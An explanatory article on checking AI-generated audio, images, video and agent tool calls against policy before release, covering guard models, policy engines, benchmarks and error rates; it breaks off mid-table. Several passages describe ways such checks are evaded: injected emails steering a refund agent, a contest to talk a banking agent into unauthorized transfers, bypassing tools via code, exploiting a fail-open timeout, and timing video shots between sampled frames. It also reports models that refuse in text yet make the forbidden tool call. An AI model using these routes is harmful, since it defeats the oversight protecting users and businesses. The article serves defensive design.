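# Checking AI-generated images, audio and proposed actions against policy before release or execution

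## What is checked, and at what point

AI systems produce speech, pictures and video as well as text, and many also send instructions to other software, such as to pay an invoice, delete a file or email a customer. A check before release compares such an output with a set of stated rules, called the *policy*. The output waits for a decision at the *enforcement point*, a place in the software. Some checks are ordinary programs, others are machine-learning models, and some end with a person reading a request.

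Suppose someone has used a speech service to make a cloned voice read a script and is about to publish the clip, while a shop's customer-service agent (a language model with access to the shop's software) has chosen a buyer to refund. Either output may break a policy, but the clip would be published and the refund would be made through the shop's software, so they need different checkers.

### The clip and the refund

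The speech model turns the script into an audio file on the company's servers. The enforcement point belongs there, before the customer can download or share the file. The script is easy to check because it is text, but the sound is harder. *AudioGuard* (2026), a study of safety filters for audio, lists harms that a transcript would not show, including distressing non-speech sounds, the imitation of a real person, and sexual words in a child's voice. So the recording must be checked too, usually by a *guard model*, a machine-learning model that judges content (or a proposed action) against a policy.

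ElevenLabs, which sells synthetic speech, checks at more than one point. According to its *Safety* page, the company blocks the cloning of celebrity and other high-risk voices, which stops some clips before any audio exists. An older version of the page described automated systems that scan content and either block it or flag it for a human moderator. Once a clip has passed, the customer has the file, and listeners hear it on phones and platforms that the company does not run.

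The refund takes a different path. A language model cannot move money. It writes text, and the software around it reads some of that text as a request to run a named function with given arguments. Such a request is a *tool call*, and here it might look like this:

```json
{
  "tool": "issue_refund",
  "arguments": {
    "charge": "ch_8842",
    "amount": 180,
    "currency": "USD",
    "reason_code": "damaged_item"
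  }
}
```

The notation is JSON, a common format for structured data. *Serialization* means writing data out as text or bytes, as here, so that another program can read it. A tool call is one kind of *action description*, meaning any machine-readable statement of what an AI system proposes to do, including a click on a screen or a command to a robot.

Many agents call tools through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting models to software. As Microsoft described the process in April 2026, the model picks a tool and fills in the arguments, the client program serializes the request and sends it to a server, and the server executes it. The protocol has no built-in step that checks whether the agent is allowed to call that tool with those arguments, so one has to be added.

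Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, adds the check as a hook, a piece of code that the agent's framework must run before every tool call and wait on for an answer. The hook uses a *policy engine*, a program that applies written rules to structured input and returns a decision without using a model. Uchibeke's sample refund policy requires an amount, a currency and a reason code. It denies the refund if the amount exceeds a per-transaction limit, or if the currency or reason code is not on its list of allowed values. A $100 limit would block the $180 refund above, while a $500 limit would let it go on to the payment company and the buyer would get the money, provided the currency and reason code are allowed.

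A tool's presence in the agent's list does not show that a proposed call is permitted. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes availability, which shows what an agent can invoke, from authorization, which governs what it may do. The call's arguments may not be enough to decide either, because a refund ordered by the shop's manager and one that a stranger's email persuaded the agent to issue could produce identical JSON. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the policy engine also receives the origin of the instruction, which distinguishes requests from the person the agent works for from instructions in something the agent retrieved.

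The hook also has to be unavoidable. Uchibeke places it in the framework, outside the model's reasoning, so tricking the model into requesting a refund does not switch off the check. This assumes, as Uchibeke states, that the framework calls the hook every time. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, distinguish voluntary compliance, where the agent calls the checker itself and may skip it, from enforced compliance, where every action must pass through the checker before it runs. They add that an agent that can write and run code might reach the payment system directly, without the governed tool.

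### Possible decisions and possible errors

A checker can allow an output, block it, change it before release, or escalate it, which means holding it until a person decides. A change might cut a private phone number out of a clip or lower a refund to the limit. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats human review as what distinguishes action control from ordinary access control, because a refund can be lawful and still large enough that someone should review it.

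Running systems often support fewer of these decisions than their designs suggest. Uchibeke's specification includes escalation, but in March 2026 its reference implementation did not. Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, can send each proposed tool call to an outside security service. According to documentation from Pangea, which sells such a service, Copilot Studio accepts only "allow" or "block" for the whole call. If an administrator writes a rule to alter the call, for example by redacting text, Pangea's service logs a report and lets the call through unchanged.

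Every checker makes two kinds of error. It can stop something the policy permits, such as an actor's clip in the actor's own voice (a *false block*), or let through something the policy forbids (a *missed violation*). ElevenLabs acknowledges on its safety page that its safeguards "may mistakenly block good actors or fail to catch malicious ones". The operator of a guard model can often trade one error for the other by choosing the model score at which blocking starts. A lower cut-off catches more violations but also blocks more legitimate work.

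A checker that blocks everything misses no violations, but it also prevents all useful work. Kaptein and colleagues account for this by defining the goal as maximizing E[Σ*u*] subject to E[Σ*v*] ≤ *B*, where *u* is the value of a task to the organization, *v* is the probability of a violation at the task's final step, and *B* is the expected violation the organization will tolerate. An engine that blocks every task reduces both Σ*v* and Σ*u* to zero.

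The main result in *Before the Tool Call* comes from a public contest in which people tried to talk an AI banking agent into unauthorized transfers. Uchibeke, whose company develops the system under test, ran the contest. Under a permissive policy 74.6 percent of attempts succeeded, while none of the 879 attempts under a strict policy did. But Uchibeke's comparison describes the strict policy as zero capabilities and a limit of $0. The result is still useful because it shows that persuading the model was not enough to get a transfer past the engine, but it doesn't measure how many honest transfers a usable policy would stop.

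For *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote twenty simple rules that inspect a tool's name and arguments. The rules fired on 1.4 to 3.4 percent of runs with benign requests, depending on the model. At a thousand legitimate requests a day, they would wrongly stop 14 to 34, and somebody would have to sort out each one.

### When no decision arrives

A checker can also crash, time out or receive a request it cannot parse. A *fail-closed* design refuses by default in all these cases. Uchibeke's engine denies a call if the authorization service is unreachable, if no policy covers the action, or if a required field is missing. Malformed requests accounted for 173 of the 2,419 denials in the contest.

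The drawback is that nothing can proceed while the checker is down. If the policy engine is down for an hour, the shop issues no refunds for that hour, and a speech service built the same way releases no clips. Uchibeke lets operators choose the opposite, *fail-open*, during development or migration, and the log records that choice.

Copilot Studio shipped with a fail-open rule. *Copilot Studio Adds Near Real Time Security Controls for AI Agents* (Visual Studio Magazine, September 2025) describes how the product sent an agent's plan to an outside monitor and waited one second for an answer. According to Microsoft's announcement, if no answer came in time, the agent proceeded as if the plan had been approved. This keeps agents working through an outage, but it also means that anyone who can slow the monitor down by a little over a second gets the same result as a genuine approval. According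 to Pangea's more recent documentation, Copilot Studio applies a configured error behavior after a timeout, so the default can be changed.

For refunds and voice clips, failing closed (blocking the action or release when the check can't run) seems clearly right, since a late refund annoys a customer but the money from a wrong one may be unrecoverable. It is less clear that systems should fail closed when inaction can itself cause harm. For example, it would be unsafe if a hospital agent couldn't page a doctor because the policy server was restarting. Such cases need a backup route, probably a person with a phone.

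### Why check before release

The alternative is to release outputs and review them later. Kaptein and colleagues state that evaluation after execution can detect and record a violation but cannot prevent it. This limit matters more when no one can undo the effect.

Refunds are hard to undo. Stripe's *Canceling a refund*, a help page from the payment company, says merchants have "a very short window" to cancel one from its dashboard. After that, the merchant has to recover the money with a new charge, for instance by sending the customer a payment link, which the customer may well ignore. Software is even more limited. Stripe's *Cancel a refund*, the reference page for programmers, says it can cancel a refund only while the refund awaits some action from the customer, a state that most payment methods never enter. Instant bank payments are even harder to undo. Vixio's *Fed Issues Final Rule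 On FedNow Transfers* reports that the US Federal Reserve, in the rule for its own instant-payment service, acknowledged that it can be a problem for the whole industry that these payments are irrevocable and happen in real time.

Media is hard to recall after release because people copy it. In the winter of 2025–26, users of Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, produced sexualized images of real people in very large numbers. X restricted the feature on 9 January and again on 14 January. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, had sampled 20,000 images and identified 101 as sexualized images of children. On 15 January, 29 of them were still public in posts on X, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* adds that images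 could remain available at their direct web addresses after the posts were taken down. These figures cover only X, not copies that people had saved or sent on. Cloned voices spread in the same way. ElevenLabs' *Prohibited Use Policy* (2026) lets the company remove content and close accounts, but neither step deletes copies that other people have already saved.

Later review is the only option when an organization buys an agent from a supplier that provides logs but no way to intervene. It can also find patterns that a check on single actions misses. For example, ten $90 refunds would each pass a $100 limit if checked separately. As of spring 2026, both Uchibeke's engine and Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, an open-source checker for tool calls, judged each call on its own.

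### Refusal training and sandboxes

A separate check on proposed actions is useful even when developers have trained a model to refuse harmful requests, because that learned tendency may not carry over from words to actions. Gupta and colleagues tested five open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on matched versions of each harmful request, one for plain chat and others for a setting with tools such as wire transfers or changes to a student's grade. For the requests that a model had refused in chat, they counted how often the matched run with tools produced an unsafe call. Under ordinary prompting, the share ranged from 10 percent (Command R 7B) to 52 percent (Qwen3-14B). Command R's low figure makes it look safer than it is, because it called a tool on only 11 percent of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

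Some of this gap may come from wording, because the tool prompts named specific tools and the chat prompts did not. But *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) found that a model could refuse in its text and still make the forbidden call in the same interaction. With a system prompt that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 did this in 211 of the 266 cases where it refused in text. With a prompt that stressed safety, the rate for Claude was 1 percent. The two figures come from different conditions, so they do not rank the models, and OpenAI has since released newer ones. They do show how far behavior can depend on a paragraph of instructions. Microsoft reached a similar view of instructions from a small internal test with 45 adversarial prompts, where the violation rate was 26.67 percent when only the prompt told the model to follow the rules.

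A *sandbox* runs an agent in an isolated environment that restricts which files it can open and which network addresses it can reach. In Uchibeke's example, an agent with a $100 limit attempts a $500 charge. The sandbox permits traffic to the payment service, so the charge goes through, whereas a policy engine that checks the limit stops it. The sandbox is useful when an approved action turns out to do something else, such as when a permitted script starts deleting files. According to *APort Vault* (2026), a follow-up to *Before the Tool Call*, sandboxing contains the damage from an action that has already executed, whereas authorization prevents the execution. A sandbox offers almost no protection against the voice clip, because the harm begins when people outside the sandbox listen to it.

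### Content moderation and action authorization

The checks on the clip and on the refund come from separate traditions. Content moderation sorts material into categories of harm. A typical example is the filter in Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which Microsoft says uses a group of classification models to check both the user's prompt and the model's reply for specific kinds of harmful content. Action authorization comes from access control in computer security. Zhou and Zhang trace it to two long-standing principles, least privilege (giving a program only the permissions its task needs) and complete mediation (checking every protected operation, every time).

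The products follow the same division. Microsoft says its Agent Governance Toolkit "governs agent actions, not model outputs", and directs users who want to filter outputs to a separate service, Azure AI Content Safety. Uchibeke likewise puts content-level attacks out of scope. Kaptein and colleagues explain why neither kind of check can replace the other. A content filter can find a social security number in an email, but it can't tell that the agent wrote the email just after reading confidential deal data, which may be the real violation.

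Checking content and actions separately works well enough when the two are unrelated, but less well when an agent uploads an audio clip. The tool call then contains a file name and a destination, both of which may satisfy every rule in the policy engine, and a content filter that checks only the language model's text never receives the audio. Microsoft proposes a new Agent Control Specification because, it says, agent security ends up scattered across content classifiers, policy engines and application code "with no single contract" for how to evaluate and enforce policies.

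## Checking images and video

An image service can refuse a prompt before generating anything, stop generation partway through, or withhold the finished image. Checking the prompt takes little computation but shows only what the user asked for. The service can check what the user would receive only after doing all the computation to generate the image.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) describes checks before and after an image is generated. A language model examines the request and refuses it if it breaks the policy. A separate guard model, trained on images as well as text, examines everything that goes into the generator and the finished image before the user sees it. When a user asks to edit a photo, the service analyses the photo and the instruction together. This makes sense because a picture of a colleague and the words "take off the jacket" could each pass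 if checked separately.

### The prompt

Checking prompts for forbidden words is not enough, because newer generators can produce a forbidden picture from a prompt that only hints at it. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compared two diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step, with five multimodal language models, which handle both text and images. The researchers wrote or collected 1,184 prompts meant to produce unsafe images and generated ten images per prompt with each model. On a set of long, descriptive prompts, 28 percent of the images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large were unsafe, compared with 61 percent from Janus Pro, a multimodal model. When the researchers translated those prompts into Chinese, the diffusion models produced no unsafe images, while 24 percent of the images from VILA-U, another multimodal model, were unsafe.

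The diffusion models had mostly failed to interpret the prompts. On 50 prompts taken from the message board 4chan, 80 percent of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large's images were damaged, with black patches or garbled lettering instead of the scene. The share was still 75.5 percent after the researchers replaced the unsafe words with harmless ones. Janus Pro produced no damaged images. The safety classifier passed 99.4 percent of the damaged images from unsafe prompts because they showed nothing unsafe. A weak generator therefore prevents some unsafe images by accident, and an operator who upgrades to a better one should expect more of them from the same prompts.

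*InGuard* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Alibaba whose prompt check is meant to use the image generator's own understanding of language. A text-to-image model has a text encoder, which converts the prompt into lists of numbers (embeddings) that guide image generation. InGuard's prompt classifier is a small network that takes these embeddings as input. On the team's benchmark, it wrongly flagged 3.8 to 6.6 percent of benign prompts, depending on the generator, compared with 8.0 percent for a conventional classifier with its own, smaller text encoder.

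InGuard blocks the worst prompts and lets benign ones through. For prompts in between, it tries to get a safe image instead of a refusal by moving the embeddings of the riskiest words away from a list of forbidden concepts. This worked for 30 to 68 percent of the flagged prompts that would otherwise have produced an unsafe image, and the rest still need a later check.

### The partly generated image

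Halfway through its work, a diffusion-type generator holds something that looks like static, and an ordinary image classifier would make little of it. InGuard gets around this by estimating the finished picture early. The generators it covers use a method called flow matching, which treats generation as a straight path from noise *x*₀ to a finished picture *x*₁. At time *t*, running from 0 to 1, the state is

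*x*ₜ = *t* · *x*₁ + (1 − *t*) · *x*₀

At each step the generator predicts a velocity *v*, the direction from the noise to the picture, which for a straight path equals *x*₁ − *x*₀. Substituting this into the first equation gives an estimate of the finished picture from any point along the way:

estimated *x*₁ = *x*ₜ + (1 − *t*) · *v*

The generator has already computed *v* in order to take its next step, so the estimate costs almost nothing. It is rough at first because *v* is only a prediction. In an example from Z-Image-Turbo, a generator that takes nine steps, the scene was recognizable by the third or fourth. (Strictly, *x* is a compressed encoding of the picture and not the pixels, so Wang and colleagues had to train their detector on such encodings.)

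The detector runs once, when the generator has completed 44 to 50 percent of its steps. Its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of blocks that are correct) with recall (the share of violations caught), came within 0.3 to 1.7 points of the score of a detector that waited for the finished image. Blocking an image at this stage saves at least half of the steps, but an image that passes still takes all of them. Wang and colleagues note that they measured the savings in steps, not in time or cost.

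FlowGuard, another system that Wang and colleagues describe, also inspects the intermediate states and stops unsafe generations early. It decodes each state with a linear formula, which should take much less computation than running the generator's full decoder. Its training uses curriculum learning, which usually means starting with easy examples, presumably the less noisy states in this case.

With all its parts running, InGuard produced a safe outcome for 97.9 to 98.8 percent of requests, counting blocked requests as safe. A conventional pair of classifiers, one for the prompt and one for the finished image, did so for 97.0 to 98.8 percent. The two systems differed more in their effect on legitimate users. InGuard blocked or noticeably altered 2.6 to 4.5 percent of benign images, compared with 9.3 to 10.6 percent for the conventional pair. Some of that advantage may come from tuning, because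 the researchers set InGuard's blocking thresholds separately for each generator but used one setting of the conventional prompt classifier for all of them. They also built the test prompts and the training data with the same pipeline.

Such a check requires access to the generator's internals, so customers of a hosted service who receive only the finished image cannot run it. The estimate also depends on flow matching, so it would not carry over directly to models such as Janus, which generate images token by token.

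### Matching known illegal images

Operators don't need to judge some images because investigators have already identified them as illegal, chiefly images of child sexual abuse. An operator can compare a generated image, or one that a user uploads for editing, with a list of these known images. Because the images are illegal to hold, the list contains only *hashes*, short fingerprints computed from each file.

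An ordinary cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so anyone could defeat it by saving the file again at lower quality. Services therefore use perceptual hashes, which stay similar when the picture looks similar. A simple version shrinks the picture to a grid of 8 by 8 grey squares, then writes 1 for each square brighter than the average and 0 for the rest, giving 64 bits. Resaving the picture might flip two or three bits, while an unrelated picture would differ in about half. The checker counts the differing bits and declares a match if the count is below some cut-off. Microsoft's PhotoDNA, the best-known production system, uses a more elaborate hash for the same purpose.

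Hash matching is of little use against a newly generated picture, because its hash is not yet on any list. It can stop a user from uploading a known image for editing, and it can catch further copies of a generated image once someone has reported the original and added its hash. Detecting new abuse images requires a classifier. OpenAI offers one to approved organizations, and tells developers not to send known or suspected abuse material to its general moderation service.

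### Fixed-category classifiers

A fixed-category classifier scores an image for a set of harms that its developer chose in advance, such as nudity or gore. Leng and colleagues compared three such classifiers with human judgement before choosing one for their study. Two annotators independently labelled 400 generated images as safe or unsafe, then discussed and resolved their disagreements. The safety checker that comes with Stable Diffusion matched the final labels on 59.0 percent of the images. Unsafe Diffusion, a classifier from earlier research, matched 73.5 percent, and OpenAI's Moderation API matched 89.2 percent.

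The two annotators did not always agree with each other either. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, was 0.786. The formula is

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. If each annotator had called half the images unsafe, chance alone would give 50 percent, and a kappa of 0.786 would mean that they agreed on about 89 percent of the images. If they had called 30 percent unsafe, it would mean about 91 percent. On either assumption, the Moderation API departed from the final labels about as often as the two people departed from each other before they talked. It would be hard to show that any classifier is much better than this using labels of this kind.

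The Stable Diffusion checker's figure is low partly because its scope is narrow. Wang and colleagues describe it as a filter for sexual content, but Leng and colleagues also counted violent, disturbing, hateful and political images as unsafe. The checker would therefore be marked wrong for passing a bloody scene, which it wasn't built to detect. An agreement rate also combines false blocks with missed unsafe images. At 89.2 percent, the Moderation API got 43 of the 400 images wrong, and an operator would want to know how many of those were false blocks.

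The choice of classifier can change which of two generators appears safer. On one set of short prompts, the Moderation API rated 47 percent of the images from a model called Bagel unsafe, and at least 54 percent of those from Janus. The Unsafe Diffusion classifier rated 62 percent of Bagel's images unsafe and 39 percent of Janus's.

Adding a filter does not reliably block unsafe images from hostile prompts either. Leng and colleagues ran a "not safe for work" image detector over the output, discarded everything it flagged, and sent the rest to the Moderation API. On the same short prompts, 27 percent of Bagel's images and 55 percent of VILA-U's were unsafe and got past the filter.

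### What OpenAI's moderation endpoint covers

The Moderation API is free, and many developers will try it first. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, only six of the API's 13 categories apply to images: sexual content, violence, graphic violence and three kinds of self-harm. The categories for hate, harassment, illicit advice and sexual content involving minors apply only to text.

If a developer sends an image without text, the service returns a score of 0 in every category that does not support images. A photo of a racist banner would therefore score 0 for hate, which looks the same as a clean result. The response includes a field that lists which kinds of input each score covers, and a developer should check it before trusting a zero.

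The same gap affects the study by Leng and colleagues, whose definition of unsafe included hateful and political images. If they submitted images alone, and the categories were the same at the time, a hateful picture would have counted as unsafe only if it was also classified as violent, sexual or related to self-harm. Their rates of unsafe images may therefore be too low for all the generators.

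OpenAI's documentation gives the example of a frame from a war film that scores above 0.8 for violence. A news site might allow that frame and a children's app might not. OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic decisions to block. It also plans to keep upgrading the underlying model, and warns that developers who rely on particular scores may need to recalibrate. After an upgrade, a cut-off of 0.8 could block different pictures under the same policy.

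### When the policy changes and the image does not

More often, the policy changes. Suppose a museum wants to publish a picture of an antique revolver on a platform that has just decided to permit historical displays of weapons. The operator of a fixed-category classifier can raise the cut-off for weapons or switch the category off, but neither setting implements the new rule, which still forbids other pictures of guns. The alternative is a guard model that receives the written policy with the image and decides whether the image breaks the policy.

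*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives nearly the same example. The guard model QwenGuard flagged a museum photo of a revolver even though the policy it was given expressly allowed educational displays.

SafeEditBench measures the problem using about 60 pairs of nearly identical pictures. Its creators took unsafe images from an existing test set and used Nano Banana, Google's image editor, to change only the offending part, for instance by turning a weapon into a camera. Human annotators then labelled each picture under five policies, from L1, which permits everything, to L5, which forbids even a kiss. Under L5, 59 percent of the pictures are unsafe. A model's overall score is the average of its F1 scores under L2 to L5 and its accuracy under L1, where no picture is unsafe.

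The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general-purpose model that handles text and images, on one policy at a time and tested it on all five. After ordinary supervised training on L1, it scored 100 on L1 and 0 on the other four. This comparison is slightly unfair, because every L1 training example was labeled "safe" and the model learned to give that label. Training on L5 did far less damage, lowering the L1 score from 47.5 to 40.7 and the L2 score from 20.6 to 19.2. These drops are milder than the "severe" ones that Piao and colleagues report in their text.

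SafeGuard-VL, the proposed remedy, uses reinforcement learning. The model receives an image and a policy, gives a verdict with reasons, and is rewarded if the verdict matches the label for that policy. The full version first learns to describe unsafe content in captions. On UnsafeBench, an older test with a fixed policy, the full version scored 72.2, against 41.7 for the untrained base model. On SafeEditBench, however, the version with reinforcement learning alone scored 45.6, below the base model's 48.7. Adding edited image pairs to the training data raised the score to 49.4. This 0.7-point lead over the base model could easily be chance, since the test has only about 120 pictures.

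*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger test of the same ability, with 2,000 cases made from 265 images. Each image appears under seven or eight sets of rules on average, and 262 of the images are permitted under some sets and forbidden under others. Each set contains one rule for each of seven risk categories, including nudity, regulated goods, privacy and text in the image. A nudity rule written for medical education might permit an anatomical photo that a family app's rule would block.

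Three models first record facts about each image, such as whether it shows exposed nudity or a medical setting, and a majority vote settles disagreements. An ordinary program then applies the rules to those facts to produce the label. The facts about an image stay the same, so its label changes only when the rules change. Human auditors judged 95 percent of the cases they sampled to be sound.

F1 alone is a poor measure of whether a model follows the policy. If half the cases are violations, a model that blocks everything has a precision of 50 percent and a recall of 100 percent, for an F1 of about 67. The small Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 65.9, with an accuracy of 50.0 percent, on the part of the test that uses familiar policies, so it was probably blocking nearly everything. Song and colleagues therefore add a *Policy Shift Score*, which pairs cases that have the same image and risk category but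 opposite correct answers. A model gets credit only if it gets both cases right, so one that blocks everything scores 0.

| Model | F1, all policies | Policy Shift Score, all policies | F1, new policies | Policy Shift Score, new policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 19.6 | 1.6 | 9.9 | 1.1 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 59.2 | 3.2 | 54.7 | 2.2 |
| SafeGuard-VL-RL-7B | 51.0 | 4.0 | 39.5 | 1.6 |
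| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 45.5 | 57.8 | 48.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 70.6 | 50.6 | 74.2 | 55.9 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 76.9 | 72.1 | 67.0 | 70.4 |
| People | 90.1 | – | 91.1 | – |

The three specialized guards at the top of the table almost never changed their answers correctly when the policy changed. The large general models did much better, and OpenAI and Google have since released newer ones.

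PolicyShiftGuard, the team's own model, learned from matched pairs in which the same picture appears once with a policy that blocks it and once with a policy that permits it. Training penalizes the model unless its score for "unsafe" is higher under the blocking policy by at least a margin *m*:

penalty = max(0, *m* − [score under blocking policy − score under permitting policy])

Removing this term lowered the 7B model's F1 from 76.9 to 59.2. Training the model to write out its reasoning before the verdict also lowered F1, to 64.6.

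The "new policies" columns matter most to an operator because they cover rules that the model did not see in training. On those rules, Gemini 3 Flash Preview had the higher F1 and PolicyShiftGuard led only on the Policy Shift Score, so part of PolicyShiftGuard's overall advantage comes from having seen the other rules in training. PolicyShiftGuard takes about 0.16 seconds per decision, against about 6 seconds for Gemini, which matters when a user is waiting for each picture. But it still fails on more than a quarter of the policy changes. The test concentrates on images close to a policy boundary, so PolicyShiftGuard would presumably make fewer errors on ordinary pictures.

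### Blocking rates in a deployed image generator

OpenAI's image service combines several of these checks, and the company has measured them together. It wrote prompts designed to produce forbidden images and recorded what a user would have seen. With the model GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, 77.0 percent of the prompts ended in a safe image, 21.9 percent in a block, and 1.09 percent in an unsafe image that the system would have shown. The rate of unsafe images shown was 1.41 percent for a companion model, Flare, and 1.64 percent for the previous release, ChatGPT Images 2.0. None of the differences between these three unsafe-image rates is statistically significant by OpenAI's own test.

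The figure of 1.09 percent looks less impressive next to the number of prompts that needed blocking. If every blocked prompt would have produced an unsafe image, the system stopped about 95 percent of them (21.9 out of 22.99). The rate varies a lot by subject:

| Category (Sunburst) | Safe image | Blocked | Unsafe image shown | Share of unsafe stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 99% |
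| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 95% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 96% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 78% |

The last column is calculated from OpenAI's figures and probably overstates how well the system works, since some blocked prompts would have produced harmless pictures. Blocking makes the most difference for sexual content. Wrongdoing is harder to detect, perhaps because a picture of someone committing a crime can look much like one of someone doing an ordinary job.

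"Blocked" covers every stage, from refusing the prompt to withholding the finished image, so the figures do not isolate the output check. The card also gives no false-block rate, though false blocks do seem to happen. In *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer complained of wrongful refusals and showed a request for six images that returned none. The error message named the output stage and the category "sexual". This single complaint does not show how often false blocks occur. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page now lists a card for a newer release, ChatGPT Images 2.6.

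### Rare violations and wrong blocks

The share of blocks that are correct in ordinary use depends on how common violations are, so an operator cannot predict it from the catch rate on hostile prompts alone, even if that rate is high.

In an invented example, a service produces 1,000,000 images, of which 0.1 percent violate the policy. Its checker catches 95 percent of the violations and wrongly blocks 1 percent of the other images.

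- 1,000 images violate the policy. The checker stops 950 and misses 50.
- 999,000 images are permitted. The checker blocks 9,990 of them.
- Of the 10,940 blocked images, 950 are real violations, or about 8.7 percent.

So more than nine in ten blocks hit somebody who did nothing wrong, although the checker is right about 99 percent of the images. In general, if *b* is the share of images that violate the policy, *r* the catch rate and *f* the false-block rate,

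share of correct blocks = *b* · *r* / (*b* · *r* + (1 − *b*) · *f*)

Improving the catch rate hardly changes this. A checker that caught all 1,000 violations would still be right in only 9.1 percent of its blocks. Cutting the original checker's false-block rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent would make it right in about 49 percent. The share of images that break the policy matters just as much. If it were 10 percent, as it might be among accounts already under suspicion, the original checker would be right in about 91 percent of its blocks.

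An operator could have a person review every blocked image. At ten seconds each, 10,940 images would take about 30 hours, mostly spent on images the checker should have passed. That may be worthwhile if each of the 950 violations is serious, but it clearly isn't for mild breaches of a style rule.

Published false-block rates can't be used directly in the formula either. InGuard interfered with 2.6 to 4.5 percent of benign images, which would be at least 26,000 of 999,000 permitted images. But that figure counts altered images as well as blocked ones, and Wang and colleagues deliberately included benign prompts close to a forbidden category, so an operator has to measure the rate on its own traffic.

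### Writing inside images

An image can contain text that a text filter would have blocked. Song and colleagues found that text in images was among the harder categories for guard models, along with privacy, brands and regulated goods. Nudity and violence were easier because the evidence is usually visible, whereas a scam notice may differ from an honest one by a few small words.

The usual way to handle words in an image is to extract them with text-recognition software and check them as text. With OpenAI's endpoint, this would also allow checks in the hate, harassment and illicit-advice categories, which don't work on images. Extraction can fail on handwriting, decorative lettering or words bent around an object. It also separates the words from the scene, so it cannot detect harm that comes only from the combination of caption and picture.

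Image generators now render text well enough that checking it matters for more than slogans. To test whether its image models had dangerous knowledge, OpenAI had them write their reasoning and final answers to biology and hacking questions inside an image, then graded the answers. Neither model reached the company's threshold for high capability, but OpenAI still applies an image version of its biological-risk policy to everything that enters or leaves the generator. It says that the monitor enforcing this policy has precision and recall on a set of test images comparable to those of its text systems, but it publishes no numbers.

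### Video

A video checker usually examines still frames, often with text for context. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (September 2025) says the company ran its video generator's output frames through safety models, along with audio transcripts and written scene descriptions.

A ten-second clip at 24 frames per second has 240 frames, and checking them all takes a lot of computation, so a checker might examine only one per second. If a forbidden shot lasts *d* seconds and the checker samples a frame every *T* seconds, the chance that at least one sample lands in the shot is *d*/*T* when *d* is less than *T*, and 1 otherwise. At one frame per second, the samples would miss a quarter-second flash of nudity three times out of four. A user who knows the interval can avoid detection by placing a short shot between samples, so an operator should vary the timing or add frames wherever the picture changes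 abruptly.

Checking more frames also raises the chance of blocking a permitted clip. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1 percent of permitted frames and a single flag blocks the clip. If the errors were independent, checking ten frames would give a false-block rate of 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 percent. Neighbouring frames look alike, so errors tend to occur together, and the real rate would be lower but still above 1 percent. Requiring two or three flagged frames reduces false blocks but misses more short shots of prohibited content.

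Sampling frames works less well when the violation is in the movement. One sampled frame might show a hand near a face, and the next might show the hand somewhere else. The frames in between may determine whether the clip shows a slap or a wave. A written description of the scene can supply some of the missing information if the model that writes it has processed enough of the clip to identify the movement.

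## Checking speech, sound and streamed output

Many developers will begin by transcribing speech and checking the words, since OpenAI's moderation endpoint does not classify audio. A transcript leaves out screams, gunshots and the identity of the speaker. "Voting has moved to Thursday" may be an honest mistake when a stranger says it, but is far more serious in the cloned voice of the official who runs the election. A policy might allow the official's voice in a parody and the sentence in a lesson about false rumours, but forbid using the official's voice to say that sentence.

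*AudioGuard* describes a guard of the same name that can apply such a policy. It scores the sound and the words separately, then applies written rules to both sets of scores.

### From a recording to a decision

SoundGuard, the part that scores the sound, takes the raw waveform as input. It is a small classifier built on an existing network for telling speakers apart, and it returns a score from 0 to 1 for each cue on a fixed list. The list covers over 6,000 public figures, one label for a child's voice, and harmful sounds such as gunfire, screams and forced entry.

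Whisper, a speech-recognition model, transcribes the words. TextGuard, a small language model fine-tuned for this job, scores the transcript for 15 kinds of risk, including fraud, sexual content and misinformation. Speech recognition makes mistakes and loses punctuation, so *AudioGuard* converted training text to speech and back to expose TextGuard to realistic errors. This raised TextGuard's accuracy on the benchmark's speech clips from 90.2 to 93.6 percent.

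A rule *r* names a set of sound cues *S*ᵣ and a set of content risks *C*ᵣ, with a threshold *τ* for each. It fires when every score it names reaches its threshold:

φᵣ(*s*, *c*) = (*s*ₖ ≥ *τ*ₖ for every *k* in *S*ᵣ) ∧ (*c*ⱼ ≥ *τ*ⱼ for every *j* in *C*ᵣ)

Here *s* and *c* are the sound and content scores, and ∧ means "and". Suppose a rule blocks misinformation in a public figure's voice, and both thresholds are 0.5.

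| Clip | Public-figure voice | Misinformation | Does the rule fire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official's cloned voice gives a false voting date | 0.81 | 0.72 | Yes |
| The same voice reads a recipe | 0.84 | 0.03 | No |
| Unknown voice gives the false date | 0.08 | 0.74 | No |
| Cloned voice gives the false date over loud music | 0.46 | 0.70 | No |

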